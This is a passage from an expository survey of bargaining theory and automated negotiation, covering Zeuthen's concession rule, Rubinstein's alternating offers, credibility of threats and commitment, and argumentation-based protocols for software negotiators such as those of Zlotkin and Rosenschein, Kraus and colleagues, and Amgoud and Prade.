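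The rule also determines how large a concession has to be. With no threat, the first agent must reduce its demand from 8 to just under 6 before its limit exceeds the second's and the second has to move. Under the threat, the second agent must move instead, raising its offer to the first from 4 to just over 6. The outside option requires the same concession.

These steps lead to Nash's solution because the agent with the higher limit always has the proposal with the larger Nash product. At (0, 0), the products are 16 for the proposal 8–2 and 24 for 4–6. Under the threat, they are 9 × 7 = 63 and 5 × 11 = 55. Each concession has to raise the product of the conceding agent's proposal above that of the other's, and this continues until neither agent can raise it further. Dias and Vetschera point out that, with some utility functions, agents that consider only small changes to their offers can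 get stuck before they reach the largest product.

It is less clear why a self-interested agent should follow the rule. Suppose each agent has one chance to concede or hold out. If both hold out, talks fail, and if both concede, each gets only what the other offered. This game has three equilibria, as Binmore and colleagues note in their survey. In two of them, one agent concedes and the other holds out, and in the third, both choose at random. In that third equilibrium, with the proposals above and no threat, the first agent holds out two thirds of the time and the second agent holds out half the time, so talks fail one time in three. With the threat, the chance of failure falls to about 16%, but failure is much worse. Harsanyi had to add further principles of rationality to single out the equilibrium in which the agent with the lower limit concedes.

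Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, made a different objection. The bargainers repeatedly see offers change, yet at each round they consider only the possibility that one side will capitulate completely, which he called almost perverse. In Dias and Vetschera's version, each side expects a compromise somewhere between the current offers, and its confidence is the weight it puts on its own offer. If both are equally confident, they still reach Nash's solution. If the first agent is twice as confident as the second, and there is no threat, the split is about 6.7–3.3. An agent can therefore also use persuasion to get larger concessions without changing the disagreement point, by making its counterpart less confident of getting its way.

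### Threats that nobody would carry out

So far the first agent has been able to commit to its threat. If it can't, the threat is not credible, because after a refusal the agent would get −1 by carrying it out and 0 by dropping it. The disagreement point then returns to (0, 0) and the split to 5–5.

A Nash equilibrium can include a threat that would also harm the agent making it. If the first agent plans to carry out the threat after a refusal, the second agent's best response is to give in, so the first never has to act on its plan. Subgame perfection, a stricter requirement that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, rules out such threats. It requires each agent's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game, including points that the agents never expect to reach, and after a refusal the first agent would do better not to harm itself.

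The same test determines how two agents would divide the 10 units if they took turns making offers, as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, one unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now, and 0.9 is called the discount factor. The agent who receives an offer will accept anything worth at least as much as making its own offer a round later. So if the proposer keeps x, the other agent must get 0.9x. These shares add up to 10, so the first proposer gets about 5.26 and the other about 4.74, and they agree at once. As the rounds become very short, the split approaches 5–5.

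The first agent's announcement that it will never accept less than 7 has no effect in this model, because holding out would leave it worse off than accepting a reasonable offer. The division depends on how much each agent loses by waiting. If both agents discount future payoffs and the first agent's discount rate is twice the second's, the first gets only a third of the units when rounds are short. If each agent instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer that loses even slightly less than the other takes all 10 units.

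Rubinstein's model also reduces the effect of an outside option. Suppose that the first agent can leave at any time after refusing an offer and get 4 units elsewhere. With short rounds it can get about 5 by staying, so it would never leave, and the second agent has no reason to offer more. The split stays at 5–5, whereas Nash's formula would give 7–3 if the exit were treated as the disagreement point. An exit worth 6 does matter, because the first agent would take it rather than accept 5, but it raises the first agent's share only to 6, compared with 8 under Nash's formula. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the prediction that outside options matter only if a bargainer would really leave performed well compared with the conventional one.

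An alternative worth 4 produces a 7–3 split only if the first agent can get it without choosing to leave. For example, if every refusal is followed by a small chance that an outside event ends the talks and leaves the agents with 4 and 0, the first agent gets about 7. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that as this risk becomes negligible, the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution. The paper finds the same when the pressure to agree comes from impatience.

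The other way is for the first agent to receive the income while the dispute continues. If the agents are dividing profits of 10 a day, and the first earns 4 a day without a deal while the second earns nothing, the split again approaches 7–3. A seller who can rent out a van while negotiating its sale is therefore in a stronger position than one who only knows of another buyer offering a low price.

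The second agent tests the threat by asking whether the first would accept −1 just to do harm. It tests the persuasive claim about 4 units by asking whether the alternative exists and whether the first agent would get it without giving up a better deal. A copy of a rival's offer helps show that the alternative exists, but not that the first agent has no better deal to give up. If the second agent refuses and talks collapse, a first agent with a real alternative gets its 4 units. One that invented the alternative gets nothing, which is still better than the −1 from carrying out the threat.

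These predictions depend on the bargaining procedure. The survey describes a variant by Avner Shaked in which an agent can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a fast telephone market. The agent can then present its offer as final, but this threat to leave is credible in only some equilibria. The smallest unit of money can also matter. If two agents divide a dollar in whole cents, and each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. Software agents may exchange offers in milliseconds and quote prices in whole cents, so the unique 5–5 prediction may not apply to them.

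### What makes a threat credible again

Slantchev groups the remedies into three kinds: reducing one's freedom of action (through binding contracts and delegation), changing one's future payoffs (through repetition and reputation) and manipulating risk.

A contract can commit the first agent to its threat by requiring it to pay a third party whenever it fails to carry the threat out. If refusal means there is nothing left to divide, a payment of just over 1 is enough, because carrying out the threat lowers the agent's payoff by 1. But if the two could still settle for 5–5 after a refusal, carrying out the threat lowers its payoff by 6, from 5 to −1, so the payment must be more than 6. The third party might also agree to cancel the contract for a small fee, as with the bet made by Schelling's house buyer.

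Delegation, like automatic retaliation, takes the decision away from the party that would regret it. An owner can leave the decision to a program, but the counterpart has to know this before it responds. If the owner can still switch the program off, the counterpart should consider the owner's incentives rather than the program's instructions.

Repetition can make a threat worth carrying out if doing so brings better deals later. Suppose two agents divide 10 units in every round. If the first agent punishes a refusal, it gets 7 in each later round, and if it lets the refusal pass, it gets 5. By punishing, it loses 1 unit now and gains 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 1/3. If it could still have settled for 5–5 in the current round, it also gives up those 5 units, so it loses 6 in total and its discount factor must be at least 3/4. Repetition makes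 the threat possible but doesn't guarantee it, because splitting the units 5–5 in every round, with no threats, is also an equilibrium.

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows how letting proposers choose the size of a measure can undermine a threat to end cooperation. Two members take turns proposing a measure from which the proposer gains x and the other member loses x. The other member can veto it, but loses c by doing so. In a single round, that member would accept any loss up to c. If a veto also ends cooperation, so that all later proposals are empty, the member would accept a loss of up to c × (1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But a proposer who is supposed to submit an empty measure would prefer one just small enough to escape a veto, and if proposers are free to do that, the threat no longer works. Setting a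 minimum size for measures can preserve the threat.

Reputation can make a threat work even if the first agent is not committed to it, as long as the second suspects that it might be. Suppose the second agent can accept 3 units or hold out for 5, and gets −5 if the first carries out its threat. Its critical risk is 20%, so it accepts 3 if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the first agent always carries out its threats. This gives an ordinary agent a reason to act as if it always carries out its threats. The same 20% threshold applies if the first agent instead manipulates risk with a randomised threat like Alice's.

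In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce apply Nash's theory to an infinitely repeated game in which the players can also sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's single encounter. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen also study parties in a continuing relationship, such as two firms considering a merger, who choose how to treat each other until they reach an agreement. Here a threat is a way of behaving during the talks, so the other side can observe it.

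### When both sides commit

If commitment is worth 2 units to the first agent, the second has a reason to commit too. But if both bind themselves to take at least 7, neither gets anything, just as Schelling's buyer and seller could not make a sale once both had signed contracts.

Agents might foresee this and demand less, but Nash's demand game, in which both agents name a final demand at the same moment, does little to predict what they will demand, because any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are an equilibrium. Nash narrowed these down by making the agents slightly unsure how many units there are. Asking for a little more then risks the whole deal, and the agent with more to lose is more cautious, which moves the demands towards his solution. This depends on both agents having to name a demand, and the result is much worse if they can also choose to stay flexible.

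Pei (2025) sets out the argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, building on work by Ellingsen and Miettinen. Each agent can stay flexible or give up a small amount to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, they get 5 units each. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the other takes the rest. Committing to 5 or less is pointless, since a flexible agent does at least as well without giving anything up. Any two commitments that agents might make will therefore clash, because they add up to more than 10. This means a demand for 7 succeeds only against a flexible agent, which would also accept a demand for all 10, so neither agent will commit to less than 10.

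In one equilibrium, one agent commits and takes everything. In another, each agent chooses at random whether to commit. If committing costs 0.1 units, each commits 98% of the time, talks fail 96% of the time, and each gets 0.1 units on average. If it costs 2 units, each commits 60% of the time, talks fail 36% of the time, and each gets 2 units on average. Both agents therefore do worse in this equilibrium when committing costs less. A program that can publish an irrevocable demand at almost no cost is close to the 0.1-unit case.

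The cost of backing down has a different effect from the cost of committing. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, agents make demands before they know how costly it will be to abandon them. According to Binmore and colleagues' survey, Crawford found that talks can fail, and that raising the cost of abandoning a demand does not necessarily make failure less likely. Dutta (2023) also derives commitment from the cost of conceding, but lets that cost depend on what the agents have demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. When conceding is very costly, they reach Ehud Kalai's solution, in which their gains over disagreement are in a fixed ratio. If that ratio is one to one, they split the 10 units as in Nash's solution. Dutta's model also has equilibria in which the agents change their demands gradually and agree only after a delay.

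Pei's own contribution is to add precedent. In his repeated game, the last division the agents reached becomes the default whenever both stay flexible. An agent that once lets the other take everything may be stuck with that division, so staying flexible is risky and committing to 5 protects an agent's position. Against an agent committed to 5, a demand for more than 5 fails. Pei proves that if the agents are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round. They still occasionally demand everything, but the share of the surplus they lose becomes negligible. So commitment this easy to make, which ruins a single encounter, can support a fair division in a long relationship, although Pei does not show that agents will settle on these equilibria.

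### Binding promises, and threats combined with promises

A binding promise can increase the total number of units the agents receive, whereas a binding threat moves units from one agent to the other. Suppose the first agent has 4 units. It can keep them or give them to the second agent, who can turn them into 10 and then decide how to divide the 10. Without a binding promise, the second agent would keep all 10, so the first agent keeps its 4 and the second gets nothing. If the second agent can bind itself to share, the two can agree on a division. With (4, 0) as the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives 7 units to the first agent and 3 to the second, so each gets 3 more than it would without the promise.

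*Strategic negotiations for extensive-form games* (De Jonge and Zhang, 2020) studies games in which agents move in sequence. The standard analysis assumes that agents choose each move individually and can't bind themselves to later ones, which often leads to outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative. De Jonge and Zhang let the agents negotiate binding agreements about their future moves. They define a new equilibrium concept for this case and show that it gives more efficient outcomes.

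Enforcing agreements does not necessarily make threats enforceable. Both agents must consent to an agreement, and the second would not sign one that permits the first to harm it. A platform that enforces only what both agents have signed would therefore enforce the promise to share the 10 units but not the threat to leave the second agent with −5. The first agent would need another way to commit to the threat.

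Many negotiators use threats and promises together. In the reputation example, the second agent accepts 3 units only if it thinks the chance of harm is at least 20%. If the first agent promises an extra unit for accepting, and the second trusts the promise completely, a 10% chance of harm is enough. If the second thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting the extra unit, the chance of harm must be at least 15%. A promise can therefore make up for a weak threat, but the first agent gives up some of what the threat would have won.

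Zagare and Kilgour, in *Modeling threats and promises*, analyse this carrot-and-stick approach with a model of diplomacy, which they apply to the Munich crisis of 1938. When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which deterrence works and nobody tries to overturn the status quo. But the same uncertainty makes all-out conflict and failed attempts at a fait accompli possible, and neither can happen in their model if the players know each other's preferences. In the division of 10 units, for example, a first agent that overestimates how much the second fears the threat will offer too little, and the second will refuse.

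## Protocols and logics built for software negotiators

Before two programs can bargain, someone has to decide which offers they may make, in what order, and what happens if they don't agree. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, call these rules a protocol and an agent's way of behaving under them its strategy. They look for protocols under which no company could gain by building an agent that departs from the recommended strategy. They think game theory fits programs better than people, because a program follows a strategy that someone fixed before the negotiation began.

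### Joint plans and worth

A state-oriented domain consists of the possible states of the world, the agents, the joint plans that can move the world from one state to another, and the cost of each role in each plan. An agent's goal is the set of states that would satisfy it. Since the agents act on the same world, they can help or hinder each other without meaning to. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a couple who share a car. On weekdays, whoever drives to work leaves the other without a car. At the weekend, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife frees the space when she drives to a baseball game.

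Their main example uses blocks on a table with three slots, where picking up a block or putting one down counts as one operation. A white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2 and two grey blocks are in slot 3. The white agent wants the white block in slot 2 and the black agent wants the black block in slot 1, each resting on another block and not on the table. Either agent alone could reach its goal in two operations by putting its block on top of the other agent's. To satisfy both, they must first put a grey block in each of slots 1 and 2 as a base, which brings the total to eight operations. One role in this plan takes six operations and the other takes two.

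The agents can't pay each other, so they share the work by drawing lots for the roles. A deal belongs to the negotiation set if neither agent would do better without it, and if no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. If the agents compare deals with the effort of 2 that each would spend alone, the set is empty, because neither wants to spend more than that. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore measure deals against an agent's worth, the most effort it would be willing to spend to reach its goal. They prove that the set contains a deal exactly when, for some joint plan, the two worths add up to at least the plan's total effort and each worth is at least the effort of the role that takes less.

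Suppose the white agent's worth is 3 and the black agent's is 6. Together they exceed the cost of the plan by 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, as Nash's solution does, and this splits the surplus equally. The white agent gets the cheap role with probability 7/8:

white agent's gain = 3 − (7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6) = 0.5

black agent's gain = 6 − (1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6) = 0.5

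The black agent expects to do 5.5 units of work and the white agent only 2.5, although they differ only in how much they care. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the more work an agent is willing to do, the larger its expected share.

The deal is attractive only if the alternative is that nobody moves a block. Both agents can do better by pursuing only one of the goals. If they toss a coin to choose whose, and the black agent does the two operations either way, the white agent gains 1.5 on average and the black agent gains 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein extend their protocol to cover such deals and show that both agents may prefer one even when a deal that achieves both goals is available.

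### Pretending not to care

The black agent has a reason to understate its worth. If it claims 5.2 instead of 6, the apparent surplus falls to 0.2, which the agents split equally. The black agent then expects to spend 5.1, so its real gain is 0.9, and the white agent gains only 0.1. But if the white agent also understates its worth, claiming 2.5 instead of 3, the two claims total 7.7, which no longer covers the cost of the plan, so there is no deal.

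Zlotkin and Rosenschein study what agents should declare when each knows the other's goal but not how much the other values it. For encounters like this one, they suggest that each agent declare the cost of reaching its goal alone plus half the shortfall, but never more than the goal's true worth to it. Here that comes to 2 + (8 − 4) ÷ 2 = 4. The black agent declares 4, but the white agent can declare only 3, so the total is 7 and talks fail. The black agent could have secured a deal by declaring 5. They acknowledge that in such cases their strategy is neither efficient nor stable, and conjecture that a protocol with more ways to resolve conflict would fix this.

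A different problem arises when reaching a goal alone would cost each agent more than the goal is worth to it. Suppose two agents want to swap two blocks. The swap would cost either agent 4 alone but 2 each if they work together, and it is worth 3 to each. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a strict and a tolerant mechanism, and neither gives agents a reason to declare their true worth. The strict mechanism ends talks if both agents declare less than the cost of acting alone, so these two get nothing if they are honest. The tolerant mechanism lets them continue and make the deal, but when the roles cost different amounts, each agent has a reason to declare even less and leave more of the work to the other.

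Agents can also lie about what they want. In another example, each agent wants to reverse the order of the blocks in a different slot and leave the other slot unchanged, so only one can succeed. Reversing a slot would cost an agent 8 alone, but only 2 each if both help. If they toss a coin, each gains 6 when it wins and loses 2 when it helps the other, an average gain of 2. But one agent could pretend that a different arrangement, which it could reach alone at a cost of 6, would satisfy it just as well. It then appears to gain only 4 from winning, so the protocol compensates by giving it a 4/7 chance of winning. Its real average gain rises to about 2.57, and the honest agent's falls to about 1.43. The lie isn't tested because the real goal costs less to reach together, so the agents never have to carry out the invented alternative.

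### Threatening to do nothing

Because agents in these domains benefit from each other's actions, an agent can make a passive threat, which is a threat to hold back. Suppose the wife would gain 3 from going to the baseball game and the husband would gain 8 from having the garage empty. She has the only key, so he can't move the car himself. If she goes without bargaining, she gets 3 and he gets 8. But suppose she can bind herself to stay at home unless he takes over some of her chores, and each unit of chores he does lowers his gain by 1 and raises hers by 1. If she stays at home, both get nothing. Nash's formula then divides the total of 11 equally, so he does 2.5 units of chores and each ends up with 5.5.

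The threat works because she would lose 3 by staying at home and he would lose 8, and she gains half the difference. If he had his own key and could move the car at a loss of 2, he would lose only that much if she stayed at home, and the same formula would leave her with 2.5 instead of 3. A passive threat is therefore useful only if the agent's inaction would hurt the counterpart more than the agent.

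The wife's threat to do nothing is also limited in how much it can extract. If she does nothing, the husband is no worse off than if she did not exist, so he will never give up more than the 8 that her trip was worth to him. A threat of active harm, like the one in the division of 10 units, has no such limit. It is also debatable whether the wife is making a threat at all. She is if the baseline is what she would normally do, but if the baseline is that the car stays in the garage, she is offering to move it in return for something.

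Her threat has the usual credibility problem, since after a refusal she would still rather see the game. A threat to withhold help is credible when the agent making it can do well alone, as in one case covered by Zlotkin and Rosenschein's mechanisms. If only one agent declares a worth high enough to cover reaching its goal alone, it may make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, the first agent pursues its own goal. The other has no reason to doubt this, because acting alone is still worthwhile for the first agent.

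### Arguments as moves

In these protocols agents exchange offers and declare their worths, but they can't give reasons. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, designed a program that can. They describe each agent by its beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. An agent's desires may conflict, as when it wants both to earn money today and to go on holiday. Its goals are a consistent subset of its desires, and its intentions are the steps it plans towards those goals. If a step depends on another agent, the agent may need an argument, which is a message meant to change the other agent's intentions.

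The logic attaches a time to every belief, goal and message, so that a rule can refer to past requests and future punishments. For example, an agent generates a threat after its counterpart refuses a request for an action. The agent looks for a goal that the counterpart values more than the one behind the refusal, and for an action it could take to defeat that more valued goal. If the threat would be credible and appropriate, the agent repeats the request with the threat attached. Kraus and colleagues imagine robots on Mars, one of which needs another's camera to search a dimly lit area. If the other robot refuses, the first can threaten to smash the camera's lens or promise to help sort the other's mineral samples.

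The program tries six types of argument in a fixed order, starting with the mildest:

| Order | Argument | What the agent has to find first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevailing practice | A third agent with the same goals that has done what it is asking for |
| 2 | Precedent | A past action by the counterpart that conflicts with its reason for refusing |
| 3 | Past promise | An earlier offer by the counterpart to do this in return for a favour |
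| 4 | Self-interest | A desire of the counterpart's that the requested action would serve |
| 5 | Promise of reward | Something the counterpart wants that the agent can do cheaply and the counterpart can't do |
| 6 | Threat | An action that would block something the counterpart wants |

According to Kraus and colleagues, threats have the greatest immediate effect, but carrying them out can leave the agent worse off, and failing to do so makes them lose their force. Appeals to practice or precedent are weaker, but an agent can use them as often as it likes. Promises come before threats because rewards encourage cooperation, which generally benefits everyone.

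The counterpart's abilities also affect which arguments can work. An appeal to self-interest is useless against an agent that draws every conclusion from what it knows, because it would already have noticed its own interest. An agent with no memory can't track reputations, so nobody would have a reason to carry out a costly threat after it refuses. Kraus and colleagues conclude that only threats and promises already backed by arrangements to carry them out will work on such an agent.

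### How the program answers a threat

An agent that receives a threat calculates an acceptance value and complies if the value is above a threshold set by its designer. If neither complying nor being punished would change the length of the agent's plans, the formula reduces to

acceptance value = 3 × (value of complying + 1) ÷ (expected value of refusing + 1)

The expected value of refusing depends, as before, on the probability q of punishment, which the agent estimates as the share of past threats the threatener has carried out. Suppose complying is worth 35 to the agent, and refusing is worth 50 if nothing happens and 20 if the threatener follows through. With a threshold of 3, the agent complies if q is above 50%, which is also its critical risk. A threshold of 4 makes it more stubborn, so it holds out until q is above 80%.

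The full formula departs further from expected utility. It counts the steps in the agent's plans and gives double weight to the comparison of steps that need another agent's help. Kraus and colleagues found its exact form by trial and error.

They demonstrate the program with two agents and four blocks, A to D. Agent 1 can move only B and C, and Agent 2 can move only A and D. In the first of two periods, the agents agree on where every block should go except B, which Agent 1 wants in position 2 and Agent 2 wants in position 6. They make the moves they agree on at each other's request, without any arguments. Agent 1 twice refuses Agent 2's request to move B to position 6. Agent 2 then promises to move A to position 6 in the next period. That is worth 25 to Agent 1, while the position of B is worth at most 15, so Agent 1 moves B.

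In the second period, Agent 2 moves A to position 2 instead. Agent 1 asks for position 6 and Agent 2 refuses. Agent 1 then reminds it of the promise, and Agent 2 complies, although it values position 2 at 20 and the arrangement with A in position 6 at only 16. The game itself gives Agent 2 no reason to comply in the last period. It does so because the program adds a reliability score, chosen by the designer, to the value of honouring a past promise.

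Agent 2 could also have threatened to move D in the second period. It could have moved D without sacrificing any of its own desires, while Agent 1 valued D's position at 25 and could not have moved it back. With the promise, Agent 2 gained a desire worth 5 and later lost 4, for a net gain of 1, whereas a successful threat would have gained it the full 5. If Agent 2 had maximised expected utility over these two periods, it would have threatened first, even if the threat were only a quarter as likely to work as the promise. The demonstration shows that a program can carry out the six kinds of argument in a sensible sequence, but not that the sequence gets good terms, because there is no run with a different order to compare it with.

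### How strong is a threat?

Kraus and colleagues specify when an agent may send a threat. Amgoud and Prade, who also worked on the scheme that separates threats and promises from warnings and tips, wanted to define the threat itself, including its strength and what would defeat it. In their paper *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue*, each agent has beliefs ranked by certainty, goals ranked by priority, and guesses about the other agent's goals. A threat has three parts: the beliefs it rests on, what the speaker wants, and the goal it endangers. For example, a boss tells an employee to finish a job today or come in at the weekend. The threat rests on the belief that unfinished work leads to overtime, the boss wants the work finished, and the endangered goal is the employee's goal of avoiding overtime.

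*Generation and evaluation of different types of arguments in negotiation*, by Amgoud and Prade, defines the certainty of a threat as that of the least certain belief it rests on. The threat's strength is the smaller of this certainty and the priority of the goal it endangers. If a boss is fully certain (1) that an employee's unfinished work will lead to overtime, and avoiding overtime has a priority of 0.7, the threat's strength is 0.7. The employee repeats the calculation with its own goals. If it doesn't mind overtime, the priority and the strength are both zero.

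Taking the smaller number gives certainty and priority equal weight. Amgoud and Prade note that a doubtful threat to something important may be more frightening than a certain threat to something minor, so they also propose a weighted rule that raises any certainty below a chosen level to that level. Suppose the boss can threaten overtime, dismissal or the loss of a bonus, and scores each from 0 to 5:

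| Threat | Certainty | Priority of the goal | Smaller number | Weighted rule, level 3 | Certainty × priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Loss of bonus | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The basic rule ranks the loss of the bonus first. The weighted rule ties it with dismissal. The last column multiplies the two scores, which is closer to expected utility, and ranks the loss of the bonus last. Multiplying makes sense only if the scores are proportional to probabilities and losses, and Amgoud and Prade don't assume this. They even doubt that certainty and priority belong on a common scale. As an alternative, they suggest comparing priorities first and using certainty only to break ties. Dismissal would then be the strongest threat even if the boss were very unlikely to go through with it.

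Appeals fit the same logic. Amgoud and Prade treat a reminder of a past promise as an ordinary argument from beliefs, and an appeal to self-interest as a reward that the listener would give itself. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla also treat appeals as rewards that don't depend on any action by the speaker, so they are close to tips.

### A strike threat

The protocol in *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards* lets agents make, accept, refuse and challenge offers, and give arguments, threats and rewards. An agent may threaten only after its counterpart has refused an offer, which prevents gratuitous threats. Each agent's refusals and arguments go into a store that the other can see. An agent accepts an offer if the offer is its most rewarding option, or if the agent has received a reward or threat that no other argument defeats.

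Amgoud and Prade describe a case in which an employee is off sick and a job is running late. The boss wants most to avoid a penalty for lateness, and secondly to avoid extra costs. The boss asks a worker to do overtime. When the worker challenges the request, the boss explains about the sick colleague and the penalty, which persuades the worker that the job really is late. The worker offers to do the overtime if it is paid, but the boss refuses because of the cost. The worker then threatens to strike, and the boss agrees to pay, because a strike would bring both the penalty and extra costs.

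In an expected-utility analysis, the boss would first estimate how likely a strike was. If paying for the overtime costs 2, a strike costs 10, and the worker would do the overtime unpaid if there were no strike, the boss should pay only if the chance of a strike is at least 20%. The logic has no such threshold. The link between unpaid overtime and a strike is the least certain of the worker's own beliefs, but the threat succeeds because the boss has no argument against it, so a bluff would have worked just as well.

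In Amgoud and Prade's logic, even a very weak argument about facts can defeat a very strong threat, because their strengths aren't compared when they conflict. If the boss could construct any argument that the worker will not strike, the worker's threat would fail. Amgoud and Prade reason that beliefs should take priority over goals, but this would let an agent dismiss a dangerous threat on flimsy evidence. When two equally strong threats make opposite demands, each defeats the other and the agents can accept neither. Two bargainers who had really committed themselves, however, would both carry out their threats.

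### Offers against arguments

Researchers disagree about whether agents need arguments. *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, by Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, compares negotiation with and without arguments in a single model, which separates what a deal is worth to an agent from what the agent thinks it is worth. Agents that only exchange offers can agree only on deals that both find acceptable. If a false belief makes the best deal look bad to one of them, they will miss it no matter how long they bargain.

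The example is a car buyer who values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12. Each $1,000 of the price counts as 1. The buyer believes that a $10,000 Volvo is safe but expensive to repair and that a $10,000 Toyota is cheap to repair but less safe. The buyer knows nothing about Hondas. The seller then says that the Toyota is just as safe as the Volvo, that an $8,000 Honda is both safe and cheap to repair, and that a new tax cut takes $3,000 off locally made cars, including the Toyota.

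| | Volvo | Toyota | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first estimate | 8 | 2 | Unknown |
| After hearing about safety and parts | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| After hearing about the tax cut | 8 | 23 | 22 |

With offers alone, the buyer would have chosen the Volvo, worth 8, but the conversation leads to a Toyota worth 23. This is persuasion because the buyer still values safety and cheap parts as before. Advocates of argumentation cite such cases as their main evidence. The survey *Argumentation-based negotiation* (2003) reports that they also claim exchanging arguments is sometimes essential, because real agents don't always meet other approaches' assumptions about rationality.

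Bargaining theorists would ask why the buyer believes the seller. In the example, the seller mentions the tax cut because she wants to get rid of old Toyota stock. If she had invented the tax cut, the buyer would have passed up a Honda worth 22 for a Toyota worth 20. A buyer who foresees this may ignore everything she says, as buyers did with Lin and Liu's dishonest dealer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein insist on equilibrium because, unless honest behaviour is the best strategy for each agent, some designer will build an agent that lies. Kraus and colleagues, by contrast, leave agents free to ignore messages or send any number of requests, and their agents judge each other's honesty from past records.

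The comparison is also somewhat unfair to bargaining. Rahwan and colleagues assume that agents who exchange offers never revise their beliefs, but a buyer can learn from the offers themselves, for example when a seller suddenly cuts the price of one model. Bargaining theory can handle changing beliefs, as the models of persuasion do, but it requires a list of the possible facts and a probability for each. A buyer who has never imagined a tax cut has no probability to revise, so the advocates of argument have the stronger case there.

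The formal results show exactly what follows from their assumptions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's conditions for a deal hold for any pair of agents in a state-oriented domain. But their theory assumes that agents keep every public commitment and that each negotiation has no effect on the next, so it leaves out the problem of credibility and the role of reputation. Rahwan and colleagues prove that argument can lead to a better deal, but that it can also leave agents worse off if they start with the right preferences and are persuaded to change them. The proofs don't establish how often either outcome occurs, which Rahwan and colleagues say would depend on how well the agents argue and reason, how much time they have, and whether they try to deceive each other.

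## Tests of programmed negotiators in simulation and against people

Simulations can measure how often threats, promises and arguments lead to better deals, at least for the agents and payoffs the researchers choose. From about 2003 to 2020, researchers tested negotiating programs this way, and some also tested them against people. None of these programs used a large language model.

### Trust and the choice of argument

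Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003), in *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, designed an agent that can back a proposal with a threat, a promise or an appeal. The agent calculates an argument's strength by averaging the desirability of the states of the world that the argument could lead to. A plain average treats every state as equally likely. Suppose a threatened strike might last a day and cost the boss 2, or last a month and cost 18. The average is 10, but if the long strike has a one in eight chance, the expected cost is 4.

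The agent then picks an argument according to how far it trusts its counterpart, because a concession is worth less if the counterpart may not deliver it. It uses fuzzy rules, which can treat trust as partly high and partly low. In the 1998 program by Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, an agent used the threatener's record to decide whether to give in, whereas here trust also affects which argument an agent sends.

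Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003) report that their model reached agreements effectively and efficiently, but its arguments were abstract amounts of utility, unconnected to any particular goods. In *Negotiating using rewards* (2007), Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues wrote that nobody had compared such mechanisms, including the 2003 one, with standard negotiation algorithms. Their claimed gains had therefore never been properly quantified.

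### Promises about the next round

Ramchurn and colleagues left threats out of their 2007 design, explaining that threats tend to break down relationships and are hard to evaluate because an agent can't be sure anyone will carry them out. Their agents use only promises, and every promise concerns the next negotiation. For example, a buyer wants a red car but won't pay the asking price, so the seller promises her at least 10% off her yearly servicing if she takes a blue car at full price.

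The protocol adds two moves to alternating offers. An agent can attach a promise to an offer or ask for a promise in return for a concession. A shared record stores the resulting commitments. When the seller makes the proposal above, it commits to selling the blue car if the buyer accepts, and to giving the discount once the sale has gone through. Each commitment becomes unconditional when its condition is met and disappears when the seller fulfils it. If the seller makes a different proposal before the buyer accepts, the old commitments lapse. If the buyer asks for the discount herself, the seller commits to it by accepting. An arbitrator can check the record to see whether both sides have kept their commitments.

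The algorithm that generates promises assumes that a concession in one round should be made up for in the next. Suppose two agents divide 10 units today and another 10 tomorrow, and that delay costs them nothing. The first agent demands 7 today. Since it is conceding less than its counterpart, it reverses the split and considers promising to ask for no more than 3 tomorrow. Before sending the promise, it checks its target, the total its designer wants it to reach over both rounds. With a target of 8, it needs only 1 more unit, so it makes the promise, but with a target of 11 it needs 4 more, so it demands 7 without promising anything. If it instead offered to take only 3 today, it would ask its counterpart to promise it at least 7 tomorrow.

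The counterpart compares totals for the two rounds. The promise guarantees it at least 7 tomorrow, and if it expects the midpoint of the range from 7 to 10, accepting is worth 3 + 8.5 = 11.5. Insisting on an even split today and expecting another tomorrow would give it 10, so it accepts. Without the promise, accepting would be worth only 3 + 5 = 8, and the bargaining would continue.

Promises speed up concessions mainly because an agent can accept a poor offer today if the units promised for tomorrow make up for it. Promises also shorten the second negotiation, since only 3 of tomorrow's 10 units are still in dispute. They also let agents benefit from differences in patience. Suppose a unit tomorrow is worth 0.9 units today to the first agent but only 0.5 to the second. Splitting the units evenly in both rounds is worth 9.5 to the first and 7.5 to the second. If the second instead takes 8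 units today and promises the first 9 tomorrow, the two rounds are worth 10.1 to the first and 8.5 to the second, so both do better.

### What the promises added

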